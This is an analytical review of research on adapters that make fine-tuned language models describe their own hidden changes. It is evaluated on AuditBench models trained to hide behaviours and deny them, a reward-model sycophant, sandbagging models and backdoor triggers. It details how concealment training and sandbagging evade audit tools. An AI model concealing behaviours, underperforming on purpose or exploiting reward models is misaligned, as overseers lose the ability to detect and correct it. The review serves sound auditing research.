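As an example with invented scores, suppose the base model refuses 16 of the 20 prompts on political persuasion, scoring 1 each time, and scores 3 on the other four. Its average is (16 + 12)/20 = 1.40. The fine-tuned model responds the same way, except that it complies fully with two of the 16 refused requests, scoring 5 on each. Its average is (14 + 12 + 10)/20 = 1.80, so the shift is +0.40 and the label is "slightly riskier". A template then turns the label into a first-person sentence, for example that the model became slightly riskier when handling political influence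 requests. The questions also come from templates, with 50 wordings and seven names for each category.

On average, fine-tuned Qwen models became riskier in many categories, especially disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Models from both families became safer on copyright. In many categories the spread between models was larger than the average shift, so the general tendency of fine-tuning to weaken safety is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

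### The Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter

Yoshida and colleagues trained two kinds of self-describing adapter on these labels. One was the standard LoRA design used in Diff Interpretation Tuning, and the other was their own Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA).

Let x be the input to one weight matrix. The base weights turn it into h = Wx, and the fine-tuning update adds d = ΔWx. With a standard adapter attached, the output is

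h + d + B\*A\*x

With DAIA, it is

h + B_D [A_h LN(h); A_d LN(d)]

where the semicolon stacks one list of numbers on top of another. A_h compresses the base output to eight numbers, A_d compresses the fine-tuning update to another eight, and B_D turns the sixteen into a correction to the layer's output. LN is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The three matrices are trained, and the same ones serve every fine-tuned model. DAIA has about 18% more trainable weights than the rank-16 standard adapter.

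In DAIA's formula, d never appears by itself, so the fine-tuning can affect the answer only through A_d and B_D. The answer therefore comes from the base model with a filtered version of the update, rather than from the fine-tuned model with something added. Yoshida and colleagues also tried adding d back, which gave slightly worse results on most measures.

The normalization discards the size of the update. For example, (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (−1, 1). A version without normalization was no better at the five-way labels, although discarding size is an odd choice for a method that has to distinguish slight shifts from substantial ones.

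DAIA also needs the update as a separate LoRA-style file. If a developer has merged it into the model's weights, an auditor would have to subtract the base model's weights first.

### What a standard adapter already receives

Yoshida and colleagues justify their design by arguing that a standard adapter receives only x, and so cannot explicitly condition on the difference that fine-tuning makes. This is true within a single layer, since B\*A\*x does not contain that layer's d, but not across the whole network, because x at a later layer already carries the effects of updates at earlier ones.

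A standard adapter's contribution can depend on the fine-tuning update even though nobody supplies the update to it separately. For example, consider a model with two layers in which every matrix is a single number. If the input is 1, the first base weight is 2 and the update to it is 0.5, the first layer outputs 2.5 instead of 2. If the adapter in the second layer multiplies its input by 3, it contributes 7.5 for the fine-tuned model and 6 for the base model. Goel and colleagues' success on held-out topics also shows that a standard adapter can use the update.

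A standard adapter receives only the sum of the base output and the update. An input of 2.5 could come from a base output of 2 and an update of 0.5, or from a base output of 2.5 and no update. Because the base model is always the same, the adapter can learn what the base model's activations usually look like and detect departures from them, but this is presumably harder than receiving the update directly. The argument therefore supports at most the claim that DAIA makes the difference easier to use.

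DAIA's separation is also incomplete. From the second layer onwards, x includes DAIA's corrections from earlier layers, so Wx is not what the base model would have computed on the same question. Computing that would require running the original model alongside, as Goel and colleagues suggested.

### Results on unseen models and categories

The researchers trained the adapters on nine of the categories and held out four: financial harm, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion. They tested the adapters on new models in the nine training categories, on the training models in the four held-out categories, and on new models in the held-out categories.

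The table gives macro-F1 scores from the first version of the paper for answers of safer, unchanged or riskier. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the three labels, so a method can't do well by always giving the most common label. The probe is a small classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of the question.

| Method | Qwen, new models | Gemma, new models | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories | Qwen, both new | Gemma, both new |
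|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Most common label | 28.1 | 26.2 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, no adapter | 10.7 | 9.0 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Probe | 72.6 | 60.0 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 45.3 | 46.0 |
| Standard adapter | 68.5 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| DAIA | 70.5 | 61.4 | 58.4 | 50.2 | 62.3 | 36.0 |

Without an adapter, the models are worse than chance at describing their own shifts. Both adapters do much better, except on Gemma when the model and the category are both new, where neither is far above chance. DAIA beats the standard adapter by 5.5 points on new models, 1.3 on new categories and 0.5 when both are new, averaged over accuracy and macro-F1, three and five labels, and both base models.

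On new models, the probe beats the standard adapter on average, and Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that current self-describing adapters may largely be simple classifiers over internal states. They also trained probes on single layers. For new Qwen models, the best of these used the first layer and had a macro-F1 of about 85. Fine-tuning has had little chance to affect the internal states by that layer, so this probe is probably recognising which category the question names and giving that category's usual shift.

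The revised version of the paper separates training and test models more strictly. Many of the 213 models are closely related. For example, 17 of the Qwen models come from one research group, and 11 of those look like checkpoints of a single training run. The first version split the models at random, so checkpoints of the same run could end up in both the training and test sets. The revised version puts all models from the same Hugging Face account in one set. DAIA's macro-F1 on Qwen, now averaged over three training runs, fell from 70.5 to 57.9 on new models, and from 62.3 to 43.5 when the category was new as well. It did not fall on the training models, where relatives make no difference. This is what one would expect if near-copies had inflated the earlier scores, though other changes between the versions may have contributed.

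The revised version also varies what DAIA's two branches receive:

| Input to the two branches (Qwen) | New models | New categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base output and update, separately (DAIA) | 57.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| Base output to both | 60.7 | 28.4 | 32.3 |
| Update to both | 43.3 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| Sum of base output and update to both | 65.3 | 42.4 | 34.3 |

The DAIA in the second row receives only the base output, so according to the formula it never receives the fine-tuning update. It would therefore have to give the same answer for every fine-tuned model, and could only learn how each category usually shifts. Yet on new models in familiar categories, its macro-F1 is slightly higher than the full DAIA's. The full DAIA is more accurate there (72.6% compared with 60.6%), so it does seem to extract something about the particular model. But a macro-F1 of around 60 in this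 setting is not by itself evidence that an adapter has extracted information from a weight difference.

A rule about familiar categories no longer helps with new ones, and the version without the update falls to chance. When the model is also new, DAIA scores 11 points higher than that version. This is better evidence that the adapter extracts some information from unfamiliar models, but it is thin because it comes from 48 measured shifts, across 12 models and four categories.

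In the last row, both branches receive the sum of the two outputs. This version works better than DAIA in familiar categories and worse in new ones, so separate inputs seem to help with generalization to new kinds of harm. However, the summed version's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points in the new categories.

Yoshida and colleagues suspect that nine training categories are too few for an adapter to learn how a category's name relates to what happens inside the model. If *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* is right that different types of harm share a mechanism, there should be a common signal to learn. But each category would still have its own typical shift, which an adapter couldn't learn without training on that category.

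### Patching the activations

To find out where the answer comes from, the researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another and measures how far the output follows. They took a Qwen model that had become safer in some categories and riskier in others, and for which DAIA had reported both correctly. They asked it about one category and then another, using one-token names so that the two prompts differed in a single token. They also supplied the start of the answer, "I became slightly", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

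m = log P(safer) − log P(riskier)

The effect of a patch is the recovery rate

R = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_donor − m_target)

where the target run receives the activation and the donor run supplies it. If m is −1 in the target run, 3 in the donor run and 1 after the patch, then R = 2/4 = 0.5, so the patch carried over half of the difference.

The largest effects were in the feed-forward matrices of the late layers, just before the model produced "safer" or "riskier". Patching the base-weight output h there had a much larger effect than patching DAIA's correction, which had a larger effect than patching the standard adapter's correction. The update d influenced DAIA more than its other input, h.

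Yoshida and colleagues infer that the late layers' base weights are mainly responsible for the judgment, but this may be too strong. The input x to a late layer already contains everything that DAIA added earlier, so copying Wx from one run to another also copies the results of those earlier corrections. This accumulation, which also lets a standard adapter detect the fine-tuning, makes it hard to credit the base weights alone.

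The finding about d supports the design more directly, since DAIA was meant to rely on the update. However, both runs used the same fine-tuned model and differed only in the category, so the experiment traces how DAIA gives different answers for different categories, such as fraud and copyright, in one model. Patching between two models with opposite shifts in the same category would trace how DAIA distinguishes the models, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

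### What a "safer or riskier" answer leaves out

In the invented example, two responses went from refusal to full compliance, which raised the average by 0.40. The average would have risen by the same amount if eight responses had each gone from 1 to 2 by adding harmless general information to a refusal. The correct report is "slightly riskier" in both cases, though most auditors would worry far more about the first.

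The label also depends on the base model. If the base model already helps with fraud, a fine-tuned model that is unchanged from it does too. Because the score measures only harmful compliance, fine-tuning that makes a model refuse everything, or leaves it too confused to give a useful answer, counts as making it safer. Yoshida and colleagues mention more flattery and less willingness to admit ignorance as other known side effects of fine-tuning, but none of the 13 categories covers them.

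The revised version also trains adapters to write several paragraphs about a category. A language model wrote the reference reports by comparing the two models' responses, and another judged the adapters' reports for precision (whether the claims were supported) and coverage. DAIA had higher average precision than the standard adapter in every setting, and higher coverage in all but one.

A single label would miss much of how one held-out Qwen model behaved on cyberattacks. According to the reference report, its refusals became clearer and its defensive advice improved, but it still helped disguise malicious database queries and persuade people to open infected Office documents. DAIA's report included these points and scored 5 out of 5. The standard adapter's report mentioned fewer of them, described the model as mostly stable, and scored 3.

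Every model answered the same benchmark prompts, so the detail is less impressive than it first appears. An adapter trained on many reports about cyberattacks can learn that infected Office documents usually come up, regardless of what the model it is describing did. For instance, both adapters' reports on this model mention ransomware negotiation.

### Noise in the labels

All of these scores use the measured shift as ground truth, but that shift depends on a language model's judgment of each response. Individual judgments matter most in small categories. With 20 prompts, changing one response's score from 1 to 3 moves the average by 0.10, enough to change the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier". In the category with 327 prompts, the same change moves the average by 0.006.

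Suppose that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point, and that fine-tuning changed nothing. The label would correctly be "largely unchanged" about 96% of the time with 327 prompts, but only about 39% of the time with 20. Some noise is unavoidable because gpt-5-mini ran at a temperature that lets its score for the same response vary between calls.

Three of the four held-out categories have 35 prompts or fewer. In the first version of the paper, the most common label, almost certainly "largely unchanged", was right for 72.8% of the answers about new Qwen models in the familiar categories, but for only about 43% in the held-out ones. Fine-tuning may affect the held-out categories more. But noisy labels would produce the same pattern and would also lower the scores of an adapter that described every model perfectly, so they could explain part of the apparent difficulty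 of new categories.

If the researchers scored each base model only once, any error in its scores would affect all of its fine-tuned versions. For example, an average that was 0.1 too low in one category would make them all look riskier in that category. An adapter could learn this error as if it were a fact about the category, and it would do better on the test as a result, because the test labels would contain the same error.

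The accuracy of language-model judges depends heavily on the material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares them with 6,442 human-checked labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on average, but its test cases come from adversarial attacks, whereas Yoshida and colleagues' prompts seem to be mostly plain requests. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a different judge agreed closely with a human annotator on 185 responses, with a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe compliance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that consistency also varies with the type of harm, so a good result in one category may not hold for the other twelve.

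If a judge were always half a point too harsh, the error would cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, but an error that depends on style would not. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that adding one sentence of refusal to a harmful response can flip a language-model judge's verdict, even though the response is still harmful. Fine-tuning often changes a model's phrasing. If it taught a model to open with an apology and then comply as before, the measured shift could be towards "safer", and an adapter that correctly reported no change in safety would be marked wrong.

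## Tests on hidden behaviours unlike the training examples

Yoshida and colleagues trained their adapters to report shifts in safety and tested them on other such shifts. Shenoy and colleagues also tested their introspection adapters on models that differ from the training examples in up to three ways: what the model learned, how it learned it, and whether it also learned not to disclose it.

| Test models | What was new to the adapter | What counted as success |
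|---|---|---|
| Held-out models from the training categories | The particular behaviour | A correct answer |
| Nine cipher models | The type of behaviour and the training method | One correct guess among five, condensed from many answers |
| 56 AuditBench models | The behaviours, training on documents (half of the models), training against confession | One correct guess among an agent's ten |
| One "reward-model sycophant" | Dozens of linked behaviours, mixed training methods, training against confession | Any mention of a behaviour in 100 answers |
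| Two sandbagging models | The form of sandbagging, and a design meant to escape detection | An answer that claims any deliberate underperformance |
| Two models with a behaviour already in the base model | A behaviour outside the weight difference | A correct answer |

Because the measure of success changes from row to row, the percentages for different tests can't be ranked against one another.

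### New weights and new topics

Adapters score almost as well on models whose rank differs from that of their training models. Boëlle and colleagues trained some adapters on rank-1 models and others on rank-64 models, all fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks. Without blending, the adapters trained on rank 1 scored 3.95 out of 5 on rank-1 test models and 3.89 on rank-64 ones. Those trained on rank 64 scored 4.53 on rank 1 and 4.60 on rank 64. The rank of the training models mattered much more than whether the test models matched it. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data did lower the scores, but blending reduced the drop. All the task descriptions in this test had appeared in training.

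New behaviours from familiar categories are harder to describe, but adapters can often still do it. Shenoy and colleagues' seven-category Qwen3-14B adapter had a verbalization rate of 64.4% on such behaviours, compared with about 10% on AuditBench. Both results use the same base model and adapter, so the gap is probably the best estimate of how much unfamiliarity lowers the rate overall. AuditBench differs from the training set in all three ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of unfamiliarity is responsible.

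### Encrypted harmful requests

The cipher models combine a new type of behaviour with a new training method. Shenoy and colleagues made nine of them, each with a different cipher, following a procedure that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024. Each model first learned its cipher from 20,000 harmless examples, in which it had to reply to an encrypted question with an encrypted answer and, in some versions, also write the question or answer in plain text. It then learned from 317 harmful requests and answers, all encrypted.

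The researchers attached the six-category adapter to each cipher model and asked it a fixed set of direct questions about its behaviour. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grouped the answers in batches of ten, looked for patterns that recurred across batches, and wrote five guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the five matched the true behaviour. With five attempts on each of nine models, 26 of 45 attempts succeeded (57.8%), and seven models were identified at least once. Individual answers were right only 7% to 28% of the time, depending on the model, so looking for patterns across many answers helped.

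The correct guesses describe a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but they don't mention the cipher. In one successful list, the second guess was that the model follows instructions without questioning whether they are ethical or legal. The first was that it plays down medical emergencies, which Shenoy and colleagues identify as a common false report. The fourth was that it refuses harmful requests, but inconsistently.

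An auditor with this list would have trouble picking out the correct guess. The obvious check is to send the model harmful requests, but it behaves normally when they are in plain text, so the result would look like evidence against the correct guess.

The experiment also needs a control, because an adapter trained on many harmful characters might describe any unfamiliar model as too compliant. Models that had completed only the harmless first stage would work well, since they can use the cipher but haven't learned to answer harmful requests. Shenoy and colleagues mention, when discussing a different test, that they had no benign models based on Llama-3.3-70B to use as controls. The 57.8% detection rate therefore has no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

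### How the AuditBench models learned their behaviours

AuditBench is better suited to separating the effects of training method and concealment. Each of its 14 behaviours appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. All the models are versions of Llama-3.3-70B that play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4.

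Some of the behaviours appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to instill a behaviour, both with rank-64 LoRA adapters. The first trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, which resembles how most of the introspection adapter's training models learned. The second trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour, so the model learned from descriptions of its own behaviour.

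Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour when asked. According to a March 2026 post by Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%. To train the models not to confess, the researchers used an automated system to provoke confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. One version of this training used supervised learning on the rewritten answers. The other used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples, with the original confessions as the bad ones. After KTO, the confession rates fell to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

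The second round of training produced its own LoRA update, which the researchers added to the first:

ΔW = ΔW_behaviour + ΔW_concealment

A meta-model for AuditBench therefore has to deal with an update that contains both the behaviour and the training to hide it.

### An investigator with ten guesses

Sheshadri and colleagues built an agent to compare auditing tools. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small Anthropic model, and can write system prompts for the model it is investigating and hold conversations with it. In each test it also has one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, the agent must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A language model then checks whether any of them is right, with no penalty for wrong guesses. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool.

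The most successful earlier tools use prompting. In scaffolded text completion, a second language model writes many openings, which the model under investigation continues as raw text rather than as a chat. A model trained on documents about PRISM-4 may then reproduce their content. White-box tools instead inspect or change the model's internal activations.

Useful evidence often failed to help the agent, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs where they offered text completion without the second language model, the agent never used it. In another case, a white-box tool indicated that a model's activations related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a strong clue to the model's habit of writing programs that only pass the given tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.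 Misleading evidence can also make the agent less successful. A tool meant to steer models towards honesty made some of them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, compared with 35.5% with no extra tool.

### The introspection adapter's score

Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 59% of investigations with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. One likely advantage is that the adapter's output is already a hypothesis in words, so the agent can check it in conversation instead of interpreting a list of internal features.

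The adapter's lead is less secure than it appears from these figures. In the revised AuditBench paper, scaffolded text completion scores 58.0%, and the next two tools score 53.2% and 51.6%. The agent may have changed between versions. The March post describes an agent that keeps a research log and a directory of candidate behaviours and stops after a set number of turns, while the revised paper describes a minimal agent with a token limit. Shenoy and colleagues published in April and presumably used the earlier agent. If so, their 59% and the newer 58.0% come from different agents, and a fair comparison would require running the adapter again with the revised one.

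Each tool's score comes from 56 × 16 = 896 investigations, so its standard error on these particular models is at most about 1.7 percentage points. A six-point lead is probably not due to chance, but a one-point lead could easily be. The test also covers only 14 behaviours, and a different set could change the tools' ranking.

Both methods may have benefited from earlier work with the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of AuditBench's 56 models, and Shenoy and colleagues may have considered AuditBench results when choosing the adapter's six training categories. The adapter required hundreds of specially trained models, while scaffolded text completion needs only the ability to prompt.

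### One right answer, one right guess

Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter correctly described the behaviour of 50 of the 56 models (89%) at least once. This figure is much higher than 59% because it requires only one correct answer from each model.

This measure is generous. A model that describes its behaviour correctly in 5% of its answers has a verbalization rate of 5%. If the answers are independent, its chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten attempts, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, in a hundred. Even a model with no adapter that described its behaviour correctly in 2% of its answers would have an 87% chance of passing in a hundred attempts.

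The agent's success rate can be higher than the verbalization rate because the agent collects many reports, tests them in conversation and submits ten guesses. It also sometimes finds the behaviour without the adapter's help. But it can be lower than the share of models described correctly at least once, because the agent has to notice the correct report among the false ones. (The plots behind the 50 of 56 are captioned as results of a seven-category adapter, while the agent used the six-category one, so the two figures may not even describe the same adapter.)

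Lenient judging of individual answers raises both the verbalization rate and the count of 50 models. One AuditBench model shows strong concern for animal welfare and withholds information when users might harm animals. Under the judge's instructions, "I will consistently reference animal welfare across every possible subject matter" counts as a correct description. This would point an auditor towards the right subject, but it misdescribes what the model does and omits the withholding of information, which is the more worrying behaviour.

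### Documents and demonstrations

How well the agent's tools worked depended heavily on how the models under investigation had been trained. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations when the models had been trained on documents and then taught not to confess using supervised examples. The average was 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. On this second group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with no extra tool, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

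Scaffolded text completion did especially well on the models trained on documents, scoring 86.6% after supervised training against confession and 82.6% after KTO. Its average across all four equally sized groups is 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations.

Self-describing adapters may have the opposite pattern. In Boëlle and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-14B, the ordinary adapter hardly helped with models trained on documents, even though documents make a behaviour easier to find by prompting. The models it was trained on had learned from example replies instead. Swadha and colleagues found the reverse mismatch. Their meta-models learned from adapters that stored text and failed on adapters trained only to imitate the text's effects. These results suggest that a meta-model has particular difficulty with behaviours trained into the weights by an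 unfamiliar method, even if the behaviours themselves are easy to describe.

The adapter sometimes succeeds on models trained on documents. It described 50 Llama models correctly at least once, and these must include at least 22 of the 28 trained on documents. The larger base model may help, but an occasional correct answer is weak evidence, especially from models that sometimes reveal their hidden behaviour without an adapter.

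It is harder to say how much training against confession lowers a self-describing adapter's verbalization rate. Researchers could measure this directly by applying the same adapter to the AuditBench models before and after this training and comparing the rates. The agent's results can't replace that comparison, because training against confession makes conversation less informative and may also affect the adapter's reports. Concealment doesn't prevent reporting altogether. The two AuditBench models in the base-model experiment never admitted their behaviour under direct or adversarial questioning, but with an ordinary adapter they reported it in about a quarter of answers.

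### The LoRAcles result

LoRAcles might do relatively well on the AuditBench models trained on documents, because the adapters used to train the readers also learned from documents. *LoRAcles* claims state-of-the-art performance on AuditBench in its abstract, but gives no score there and doesn't mention whether an investigator agent was involved, so the claim can't be compared numerically with the introspection adapter's 59%.

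The scores on the project's model cards, such as the 72.8% for a reader trained on personas, don't involve an agent that has to choose among the answers. The scoring method matters a lot. The Qwen3-14B reader trained on 25,000 adapters scored 30.4% on AuditBench when one correct answer was enough, but only 9.8% of its answers were correct on average. The base model can also differ, since AuditBench has both a Qwen3-14B version and the Llama-3.3-70B version used for the 59%.

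A fair comparison would give the same agent either the LoRAcle's answers or the introspection adapter's, with the same number of queries on the same 56 models. It could also show whether the two tools find different behaviours, in which case an auditor would do better to use both.

### Many behaviours with one aim

The reward-model sycophant has 52 behaviours to find, all connected with a single aim, whereas each AuditBench model has one. A reward model scores answers during another model's training, and it can have biases, such as a preference for some irrelevant feature. The sycophant learned to exploit these biases systematically and to hide that it does so. Marks and colleagues created the original in 2025, and other researchers rebuilt it on Llama-3.3-70B using synthetic documents, demonstrations and preference training to discourage disclosure.

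Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions with the introspection adapter attached. Its answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter. The model had been trained directly on 15 of the 16 and had picked up the other by generalizing. This is a good result for an adapter that had learned to report only one behaviour per model. However, with 100 answers and 52 possible matches, some behaviours it made up could match the list by chance. Applying the adapter to an unrelated model and counting matches with the same list would show roughly how many.

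The model never reported its central aim of getting high scores from reward models. For an auditor this may be the most important omission, since the aim explains the known habits and would help predict new ones. The adapter's training descriptions occasionally included a purpose, such as playing down fire risks to cause harm. But no training category consisted of models with dozens of habits that all served one purpose, so the adapter had little training in identifying a common cause.

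### Concealed underperformance

Shenoy and colleagues next tested a seven-category adapter whose training included sandbagging models, so this type of behaviour was not new to it. They used this adapter because training on sandbagging models improved its results. The test models come from an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to detect them. One model, Cedar, underperforms generally. The other, Oak, underperforms only on cybersecurity exercises and also has harmless quirks intended to distract auditors. None of the ten detection methods in the original study reliably identified the sandbagging models.

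The adapter's reports were mostly wrong in their details. A typical report was that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless given a password, which closely resembles the behaviour of the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set. With Oak, the adapter often reported the distracting quirks instead.

Because of this mismatch, Shenoy and colleagues changed the measure to count any claim of deliberate underperformance, whatever its subject or trigger. Such claims made up 33.0% of answers from the two sandbagging models and 15.8% from similar AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The difference suggests that the adapter detects something, but a single report is weak evidence. If one model in a hundred sandbagged and these rates applied, a report of sandbagging would raise the probability that the model sandbags from 1% to about 2%.

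Asking more questions gives a more precise rate for each model, but it doesn't show how much the rate varies between models that don't sandbag, which is the main uncertainty. With only two sandbagging models, the higher rate might come from something else they share with the adapter's sandbagging examples, such as response style or a detail of training. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown that the adapter detects sandbagging.

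### Behaviours already in the base model

The remaining test is the earlier one that used AuditBench models as base models. New adapters trained on fine-tunes of those models brought out the original behaviour in 8–10% of answers, compared with 22–26% for an ordinary adapter. The new adapters were trained on only two categories, harmful role-play and backdoors, and had no preference stage.

This looks like a test of whether an adapter can report a behaviour that lies outside the weight difference, but the arithmetic suggests a different explanation for the fall. Let W be a weight matrix of the original Llama model and D the update that added the AuditBench behaviour. In both cases, the examined model has the weights

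W + D + (adapter's update)

The model is the same whether or not W + D is called the base model, and only the adapter differs. The new adapter learned from models that all contained D but were labelled with other behaviours. The rates are therefore probably lower because the adapter learned to leave out D's behaviour, not because it has difficulty accessing behaviours stored in the base weights.

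## Recovering the condition that triggers a behaviour

An auditor may discover that a model has a hidden tendency to favour basketball without knowing what triggers it. Knowing the trigger is often more useful than knowing the behaviour, because the auditor can then reproduce the behaviour, measure how harmful it is and filter the trigger out of users' messages. The trigger may also suggest whom the behaviour was meant to affect. So far, meta-models have been much worse at naming triggers than at naming behaviours, and nobody has established why.

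### Asking for the code instead of the topic

Goel and colleagues tested whether an adapter could recover the trigger in their hidden-topic models, each of which talks about its topic only after its own three-digit SEP code. For each of the five base models, they trained a new adapter on the same hidden-topic models to answer with the code instead of the topic. Each adapter named the right code for 0 of the 100 held-out models.

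Random guessing would have done about as well as the adapters, which had no hits in 500 tests. With 1,000 possible codes, 500 guesses produce 0.5 hits on average, and none about 61% of the time. If the tests were independent, the result would rule out a true success rate above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. But the five sets of test models share the same 100 topics and the same recipe, so they aren't five independent samples. Treating the results as only 100 independent tests raises the limit to about 3%. The adapters could still be several times better than guessing, though not good enough to be useful.

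Counting only exact matches could also hide partial knowledge, such as a weak preference for the right digits. Stronger knowledge would be easier to detect. An adapter that always got the first digit right and guessed the other two would name the whole code about once in 100 attempts, so it would have less than a 1% chance of failing in all 500 attempts, again assuming independence. One could look for a weaker preference by measuring the probability that the adapter gives to each correct digit, much as Chen and colleagues did with their Reader's descriptions.

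Unfamiliar answers probably don't explain why the adapters failed. With 4,660 training models and 1,000 codes, each code was the right answer for four or five training models on average. If the codes were drawn independently, about 99% of the test codes had appeared as answers in training. Specifying a code also takes less information than specifying a topic, about 10 bits for one of the 1,000 codes compared with about 13 bits for one of the 7,930 topics on the researchers' list.

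### The hash analogy

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding a behaviour. They compare the problem to a short program that computes a hash of its input (a scrambled string of fixed length) and returns "yes" if the hash matches a stored value and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can list its possible outputs, but finding an input that produces "yes" is practically impossible because nobody knows how to run the hash function backwards. A fine-tuned model might similarly contain a detector that recognises its trigger without containing the trigger itself in readable form. To report the topic, the model only has to activate some version of the behaviour, which doesn't require the detector.

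The researchers call this explanation speculative to some degree, and their experiment doesn't test it. The adapters' failure is consistent with the analogy, but a poor training method would explain it equally well. A three-digit code would be easy to recover even from a real hash, since a computer can try all 1,000 possibilities. In the analogy, recovering the input is hard because the number of possible inputs is enormous, but an adapter trained only on SEP codes only has to distinguish between those codes.

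In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that all the training triggers have the same format. The reader guessed that the adapter first imitates this shared trigger and then names whatever concept comes up, and worried that it would do worse if any word could be the trigger. One of the researchers had a similar intuition and described an earlier experiment in which the group trained soft prompts to make the original model behave like a fine-tuned one. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that go into a model's input in place of words. The soft prompts worked but resembled neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The researcher gave no figures, but the result suggests that searching for any input that produces a behaviour may turn up something other than the trigger.

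### What a trigger leaves in the weights

Changing one character of the input completely changes a good hash, so a near miss looks no different from a wild guess. A trained network can respond to near misses more often than to random guesses, which gives a search something to follow. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes rank-one adapters built to respond to a numeric code. They fired on 95.3% of new prompts that contained the right code, 4.5% of near-miss codes, 0.1% of codes belonging to other adapters and 0% of random codes. Each of these adapters changes a single matrix, so the detectors in Goel and colleagues' models may behave differently.

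There is also a reason to expect the trigger to leave a mark on the weights. When training changes a matrix, each example contributes the product of an error signal δ and the input h that the matrix received. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of backdoors in adapters for image generators, models the update from n examples containing the same trigger as

ΔW ≈ −η Σᵢ δᵢ(h̄ + εᵢ)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate, h̄ is what the trigger contributes to the input every time, and εᵢ is what varies between prompts. If εᵢ is moderate, the contributions of h̄ add up, and the update becomes especially sensitive to inputs that resemble the trigger. The method therefore scans the entire vocabulary for tokens with an unusually strong response.

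A SEP code would be harder to find this way. It consists of several digits whose order matters, and the training data also contained wrong codes made of the same ten digits. The model had to respond normally to those codes, so their digits may also have affected the weight difference.

*LoRAScan* (2026) reports that in all 75 language model adapters tested, factor A's output has larger spikes for prompts with the trigger than for clean prompts. This helps confirm a suspected trigger or catch one in use, but someone first has to supply a prompt that contains it.

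A self-describing adapter may be badly placed to use marks on the input side. Take the earlier rank-1 update, with B = [1; 2] and A = [3, 4]. For the input x = (1, 0), it adds

BAx = 3 × [1; 2] = [3; 6]

to the output. This reveals the direction of B completely, but A has been reduced to the single number 3. If A were [3, −7], the result would be the same. B determines what the update does to the output and A determines which inputs cause it, so running the model on a prompt without the trigger says much more about the behaviour than about its condition. Many layers and tokens together provide more than one such number, and an adapter could in principle learn to probe A with suitable activations. But Goel and colleagues' adapters evidently didn't learn this.

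A weight reader doesn't have this limitation, because it receives directions from A as input. However, the *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B receives these input directions without their matching output directions, so it might detect a condition and a behaviour without being able to tell that they are linked. It sometimes makes a similar error when it attaches a fact to the wrong name.

### Searching once the behaviour is known

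Knowing the behaviour makes the trigger easier to find, even if an adapter can't name the trigger itself. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* considers a defender who has the model's weights and knows the attacker's objective, but doesn't have the training data. A topic adapter could supply that objective. For the basketball model, an auditor who also knew the SEP format could try the 1,000 codes to see which one makes words about basketball more probable.

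When the format is unknown, the auditor needs a broader search. Goel and colleagues point to competitions in which entrants recovered triggers for known target behaviours, often with optimisation methods such as GCG. GCG uses gradients to choose which prompt tokens to replace to make the target output more likely. Such a method would fail on a hash, which has no useful gradients. The researchers suggest combining search with self-description, and they consider their method a complement to trigger-inversion techniques.

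Another kind of search compares the base and fine-tuned models on real tasks. Swadha and colleagues built an agent that does this and writes instructions based on where the models differ. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, these instructions recovered 58–71% of the adapter's improvement. An agent like this could find a condition that comes up in ordinary work, but it would almost never enter the right SEP code by accident.

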